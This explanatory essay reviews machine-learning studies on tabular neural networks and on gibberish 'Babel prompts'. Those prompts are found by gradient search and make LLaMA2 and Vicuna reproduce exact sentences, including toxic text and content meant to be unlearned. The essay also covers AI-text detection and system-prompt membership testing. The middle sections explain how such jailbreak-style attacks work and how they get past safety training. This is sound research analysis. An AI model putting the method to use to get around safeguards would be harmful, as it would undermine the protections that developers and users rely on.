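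Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Deep Tabular Models*, tested whether neural networks gain an advantage from reusing what they learned on one task for another. They used records of 34,925 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, with 12 possible diagnoses. They trained networks on 11 diagnoses, then adapted them to the twelfth using only 4 to 200 patients, as a doctor studying a rare disease might have to. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the tree-based models predictions of the other 11 diagnoses as extra columns.

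On average across the diagnoses, a network called FT-Transformer ranked above the trees at every sample size. For diabetes, its AUC with four patients was 0.661, while CatBoost's was 0.507, barely better than guessing. CatBoost led by 0.807 to 0.770 with 100 patients, and the two were almost level with 200. A version of the same network adapted with a larger final stage scored only 0.524 with four patients but 0.830 with 200. Someone with data on only four patients has no good way to choose between the two versions.

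The experiment was also easier than real-world use, since all the data came from one hospital and had the same columns. When Levin and colleagues adapted networks to less closely related conditions, the networks' advantage over trees shrank.

Useless columns, which analysts often collect in large numbers, can also hurt a neural network's performance. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues compared ways of choosing which columns to keep in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023). They added columns of random noise, noisy copies of existing columns, or products of existing columns to 12 real datasets, then trained networks on the columns each method selected.

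Their own method, Deep Lasso, trains a network to minimise

αL + (1 − α) Σⱼ ‖∂L/∂X⁽ʲ⁾‖

where X⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th column. The second term measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in each column, so the penalty teaches the network to ignore columns it does not need. Deep Lasso then keeps the columns to which the loss is still most sensitive.

When products made up 75% of the columns, Deep Lasso had an average rank of 2.17 for a simple network, where 1 is best, and XGBoost's built-in measure of importance had 5.00. When random noise made up 75% instead, XGBoost was slightly ahead, at 2.08 to 2.33. Ranks don't show how large the differences were. In the test with products, the columns XGBoost chose gave an accuracy of 45.9% on one dataset, compared with 95.9% for Deep Lasso's, but the two methods were within three points of each other on the other seven classification datasets.

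Another group trained TabPFN, a neural network, on artificial tables in advance. It takes a new table as context, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, and makes predictions without further training, but it could handle only about 1,000 rows. *TuneTables* (Feuer, Schirrmeister and colleagues, including Cherepanova, 2024) worked around this limit by compressing a large table into a small set of learned artificial rows.

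On 98 datasets, TuneTables had an average accuracy of 86.0%, against 85.6% for CatBoost and 85.4% for XGBoost. The differences in average rank among the three were not statistically significant, and TuneTables took over seven times as long to run as either tree method. Feuer and colleagues say that they do not claim a practical advantage over tree methods once training time is included.

TuneTables also tests a fairness penalty on four datasets. The average gap between groups in how often the model predicted a positive outcome fell from 0.183 to 0.109, and accuracy hardly changed. This is much better than the 2021 results on faces and X-rays. One possible reason is that TuneTables adjusts less than 5% of the model's parameters and so has less room to overfit. However, the tests used only one split of each dataset.

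*Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) combines transformers with decision trees and tests the combination on training sets of 10 to about 13,000 rows. By then, these studies favoured pretrained networks for tables with few rows, and trees for large tables when training time mattered. They cannot settle which is best in 2026, partly because TuneTables relied on an early version of TabPFN. Feuer and colleagues expected that later versions might accept more rows, which would let TuneTables handle even larger tables.

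## Experiments on language models and gibberish prompts

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used already trained language models and changed only the prompt, whereas the experiments on faces and tables compared models trained in different ways. They wanted to know why strings that look like gibberish to people, which they called Babel prompts, can make a chatbot produce a particular coherent sentence, and which sentences are easiest to get this way.

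Melamed, McCabe and colleagues had already found unintelligible prompts that worked much like ordinary ones, even on models other than those they were computed for (*Prompts have evil twins*, 2023). Most research on gibberish prompts was about jailbreaks, but Cherepanova and Zou included harmless sentences, so they could check whether harmful ones were harder to produce.

### The design

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The search for a Babel prompt uses gradients to find token replacements that are likely to make the target sentence more probable. It tries some of them, keeps the best one and repeats. The search resembles computing an adversarial perturbation of a photo, but a token can't change slightly as a pixel can, so the resulting prompt is visibly strange. Andy Zou (not James Zou)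 and colleagues had published the method in 2023 as a way to jailbreak chatbots.

The search requires white-box access, so Cherepanova and Zou used two open models from 2023, LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna, both in versions with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) weights. They took 200 target sentences from each of four sources: the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the openings of corporate emails, and a collection of toxic text such as threats and profanity. A prompt succeeded only if the model's reply contained the exact target sentence. The models always chose the most probable next token, so their replies involved no randomness.

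| Source of target sentences | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 55% | 42% | 81% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | 40% | 30% | 66% | 71% |
| News headlines | 29% | 13% | 40% | 44% |
| Emails | 20% | 13% | 35% | 35% |

Vicuna was easier to steer than LLaMA2, and toxic text was the easiest kind to get from all four models.

The search succeeded much more often on short targets than on long ones. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on Vicuna-7B and less than 10% on LLaMA2-7B. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply, and that each later token depends more on the ones just before it. A long target also has more places to go wrong, since one wrong word counts as a failure.

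This strict rule somewhat understates how well the prompts worked. In one attempt counted as a failure, Vicuna-7B reproduced most of a sentence about a Russian album but credited it to the wrong band. When the researchers also counted replies very close in meaning to the target, success on Wikipedia sentences rose from 66% to 80% for Vicuna-7B and from 40% to 51% for LLaMA2-7B.

### Perplexity

Targets that a model finds predictable should be easier to get. The usual measure is perplexity, which is higher the more unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of n tokens,

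log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token xᵢ when it comes up. If every token had a probability of 1, the logarithm would be 0 and the perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible value.

Cherepanova and Zou used this measure to compare Babel prompts with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. For LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia sentences, the average log perplexity was 0.60 after a Babel prompt and 1.9 after the plain request. The paper labels these figures "perplexity", but some of them are below 1, which is impossible for a perplexity, so they must be the logarithm. They correspond to perplexities of about 1.8 and 6.7, and to typical token probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.15.

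The difference compounds over a sentence. At these averages, a ten-token sentence has a probability of about 1 in 400 after the Babel prompt and 1 in 180 million after the plain request. The method could succeed 40% of the time despite such low probabilities because the model always chose the most probable token, and any token with a probability above 0.5 is the most probable one.

Oddly, LLaMA2 did better with gibberish than with plain requests. Vicuna mostly showed the reverse. On Wikipedia sentences, the 7B model averaged 0.26 after Babel prompts and 0.09 after plain requests, where lower is better. Cherepanova and Zou think this may be because Vicuna's developers trained it extensively to be helpful, using conversations that people had shared. LLaMA2's result may be due to the measure, which assumes that the reply starts with the target sentence. A chatbot that started with "Sure, here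 is the sentence" would score badly even if it then repeated the sentence perfectly. The paper does not report how often the plain requests worked, which would have settled this.

Wikipedia sentences and toxic text had lower average perplexity and higher success rates than headlines and emails. The researchers found no clear trend among individual sentences, so the evidence linking perplexity to success consists of only four averages for each model, one for each source.

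When the targets were random strings of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. It therefore cannot force a model to produce just anything, although the paper's introduction claims that Babel prompts can produce "any" target response.

### The model trained to forget Harry Potter

Other researchers had trained a version of LLaMA2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that would make it produce each of 60 sentences about the books. They succeeded for 36% of the sentences, compared with 66% for the original model. The sentences also had higher perplexity for the retrained model, which fits the idea that less predictable text is harder to make a model produce.

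They conclude that this training makes the content harder to reproduce but does not prevent it. That is true of the sentences, but it does not show that the model still had the knowledge. Several of the 60 targets, which the paper describes as factual information from the books, are wrong. In one, Hermione has a white cat named Snowy (her cat is ginger and named Crookshanks), and in another, Harry's wand is made of oak (it is holly). If the search can get a model to state things that were never in the books, getting it to state a true sentence is weak evidence that it remembers it.

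The 36% is also close to the original model's 40% on Wikipedia sentences, many of which are about obscure footballers, moths and worms. Perhaps the training worked fairly well and made Harry Potter another unfamiliar subject. The researchers could have tested this by including made-up sentences about a nonexistent book series.

### Toxic sentences and safety training

The developers of LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna had trained both to avoid objectionable content, so the high success rate for toxic sentences is surprising. Cherepanova and Zou say it suggests a "lack of alignment for out-of-distribution prompts", meaning that safety training doesn't carry over to inputs unlike the training data.

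The success rates alone do not establish this, because the toxic sentences were also among the most predictable, and predictable text is easier to elicit, according to the paper. Safety training might have made toxic sentences harder to elicit than equally predictable harmless ones, and the table would not show it. A fair test would compare toxic and harmless sentences of the same length and perplexity.

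The comparison with plain requests is better evidence. For LLaMA2-7B, toxic text was the least likely of the four kinds after a plain request, with an average of 2.5, but the most likely after a Babel prompt, with an average of 0.48. This would be expected if safety training affected the model's response to ordinary English but not to gibberish. But emails had the next-highest average after plain requests, at 2.3, so the effect of the training was small by this measure.

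Getting a model to reproduce a nasty sentence is also different from getting it to help with a harmful request. The researchers already had the sentence, so they learned nothing new from the output. Someone who wants instructions for a crime doesn't have them in advance, so they can't use them as the target. Jailbreakers usually target a reply that starts by agreeing and hope that the rest follows, but it may not. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judging replies by how they start greatly overstates how often gradient-guided jailbreaks work, and that these jailbreaks work less often on larger models.

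In these four models, safety training did not stop a computed prompt from making the model produce toxic text word for word. The experiment does not show how much practical help such prompts would give someone with bad intentions.

### Structure and fragility

Only about a tenth of the tokens in Babel prompts came from the target sentence, so the prompts were mostly not scrambled copies of it. Prompts with more of the target's tokens were not significantly more successful. But prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search seems to have picked these words because naming the source of a sentence makes the sentence more likely.

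Babel prompts had about the same perplexity as random strings. On a measure of how uncertain each token is given the one before, they scored 13.08, between random strings (13.35) and ordinary prompts (12.06), so they have only a little order. Cherepanova and Zou also mapped each model's internal state after it had processed a prompt. In the LLaMA2 models, Babel prompts formed a cluster separate from both ordinary and random prompts. Prompts from an older search method fell into the same cluster, although that method succeeded only 15% of the time on Wikipedia targets with LLaMA2-7B.

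Most Babel prompts stopped working after very small changes. Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. According to the paper's introduction, removing one token cuts success to below 20%, which would mean that over 80% broke. This is consistent with the results section, but that section supports only the figure of over 70%.

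Removing the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts. Cherepanova and Zou suggest this as a simple defence, alongside paraphrasing the prompt. But they computed all the prompts without the defence. An attacker who knew about it could search for prompts that work without punctuation, and Cherepanova and Zou do not test whether any exist.

### Later research on unnatural prompts

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues explain some of these results in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024). They studied gibberish prompts for six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The last token had by far the most influence on the reply, and often led into it as naturally as in ordinary text. Of the other tokens, some were keywords loosely related to the reply, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and some had no effect.

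Rakotonirina and colleagues found that they could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the reply. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fragility of Babel prompts, because they looked for tokens they could spare, whereas Cherepanova and Zou changed tokens at random. Most random replacements had a strong effect in the later study too. More importantly, some of the same changes affected ordinary prompts in similar ways. Cherepanova and Zou did not try their changes on ordinary prompts, so we can't tell from their figures how much more fragile gibberish is.

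Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. They confirmed that computed prompts look different from ordinary ones inside a model. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with high accuracy using only a few internal values, and a developer might use one to catch suspicious prompts before the model answers. The most influential token in computed prompts was often a punctuation mark, which fits the result of removing punctuation, but the same was true of ordinary prompts.

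Neither study shows whether gibberish can carry meaning from one model to another. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They scrambled short passages, added stray characters, and then used a gradient-guided search to find versions that two small open models could translate back into English. They gave these versions to other models, with questions in plain English.

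GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions about invented facts correctly, compared with 98% when it had the original passages. It solved 53% of simple maths problems, compared with 95%. Some of this came from picking out keywords, since GPT-4o got 61% of the factual questions and 25% of the maths problems right from passages that were only scrambled. The search still raised the scores a lot, even though it had never used GPT-4o. The prompts in *Talking Nonsense* were meant instead to force one exact reply, and the paper does not test whether they transfer.

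In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents into a dense mix of symbols, abbreviations and several languages. People found the results hard to read, and the compressed texts had perplexities of 109 to 301 under open models, compared with 7 to 15 for the originals. GPT-5.4 still answered 92.5% of questions correctly from its own compressed text, compared with 94.4% from the full documents. But a model wrote this text to preserve meaning, so the result is weak evidence about Babel prompts, which a search produces token by token.

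Readable prompts can also steer a model. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions unrelated to the task. On the largest model they tested, with 27 billion weights, these raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks to 73%, compared with 68% for a method that tailored its prompts to each task. Other irrelevant prompts made models favour the first answer or answer incorrectly. The search needed only black-box access. A filter that blocks high-perplexity text might stop Babel prompts but would probably let these readable ones through.

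The success rates for the exact-reproduction test come from four models from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on current models. Companies don't give outsiders the gradients of their strongest models, but researchers could run the test on recent open ones. The computing time may put them off, since the original experiments took about 1,600 hours on high-end graphics chips.

### Binoculars and the detection of machine-written text

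Perplexity is also useful for detecting text written by AI, because language models tend to produce text that other language models can easily predict. But it fails when the subject is strange. If someone asks a chatbot to write about a capybara astrophysicist, the answer has high perplexity for a detector without access to the request, and so looks human-written.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, which Cherepanova co-wrote, get around this by using two similar language models, M₁ and M₂:

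B = log PPL(M₁) / log X-PPL(M₁, M₂)

The numerator measures how improbable the text is under M₁. The denominator measures how improbable M₂'s predictions for the same text are under M₁, which gives a baseline for machine-written text on that subject. Human writers usually depart further from M₁'s predictions than M₂ does, so a low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The passage about the capybara scored 0.73, well below the cutoff of 0.901.

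The detector, Binoculars, doesn't need to be trained on examples of AI text. Hans and colleagues tested it on news, creative writing and student essays, and it caught over 90% of the texts written by ChatGPT while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. On another dataset, it caught 89.6% of the texts by GPT-4. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English, whose writing other detectors had often mislabeled as AI-generated.

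The Binoculars detector made some predictable mistakes. It classified three of eleven famous texts, including the US Constitution, as machine-written because language models have practically memorised them. It also missed much of the AI text in languages such as Urdu. Hans and colleagues did not test it against people who try to avoid detection.

Later tests have been much less favourable. In *Mixture of Detectors* (2025), Binoculars detected 68% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 10% of human ones, a thousand times the rate in the original test. It detected fewer than 1% of machine-written texts designed to fool detectors.

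*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tests Binoculars on scientific writing from 23 versions of language models. Binoculars had a median detection rate of 2.5%, and three other free detectors had medians of 0.1% to 4.3%, so the problem is not specific to Binoculars. Newer models may not explain the whole drop from 90%, because scientific prose may be harder to classify than student essays and detection rates depend on how many false accusations the testers allow. The test used Binoculars' original pair of models from 2023, and a newer pair might do better. Still, the 2024 figures are not a reliable basis for deciding whether a student or a scientist used AI in 2026.

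### Testing whether a chatbot uses a given prompt

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (February 2025), also co-written by Cherepanova, addresses a related problem called prompt membership inference, which means finding out whether someone used a particular system prompt. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before users type anything. A company that has put a lot of work into one may suspect a competitor of copying it, but can see only the answers the competitor's chatbot gives.

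The method collects many answers from the suspect chatbot and many from a model running the known prompt, then tests statistically whether the two groups differ. The researchers found that even small changes to a system prompt could shift the answers enough for the test to detect.

The test may find a difference by chance when the prompts are the same, at a rate the user sets in advance. It may also miss a real difference, which becomes less likely with more answers. Missing a difference matters more to anyone accused of copying, because a finding of no difference may only mean that the accuser collected too few answers.
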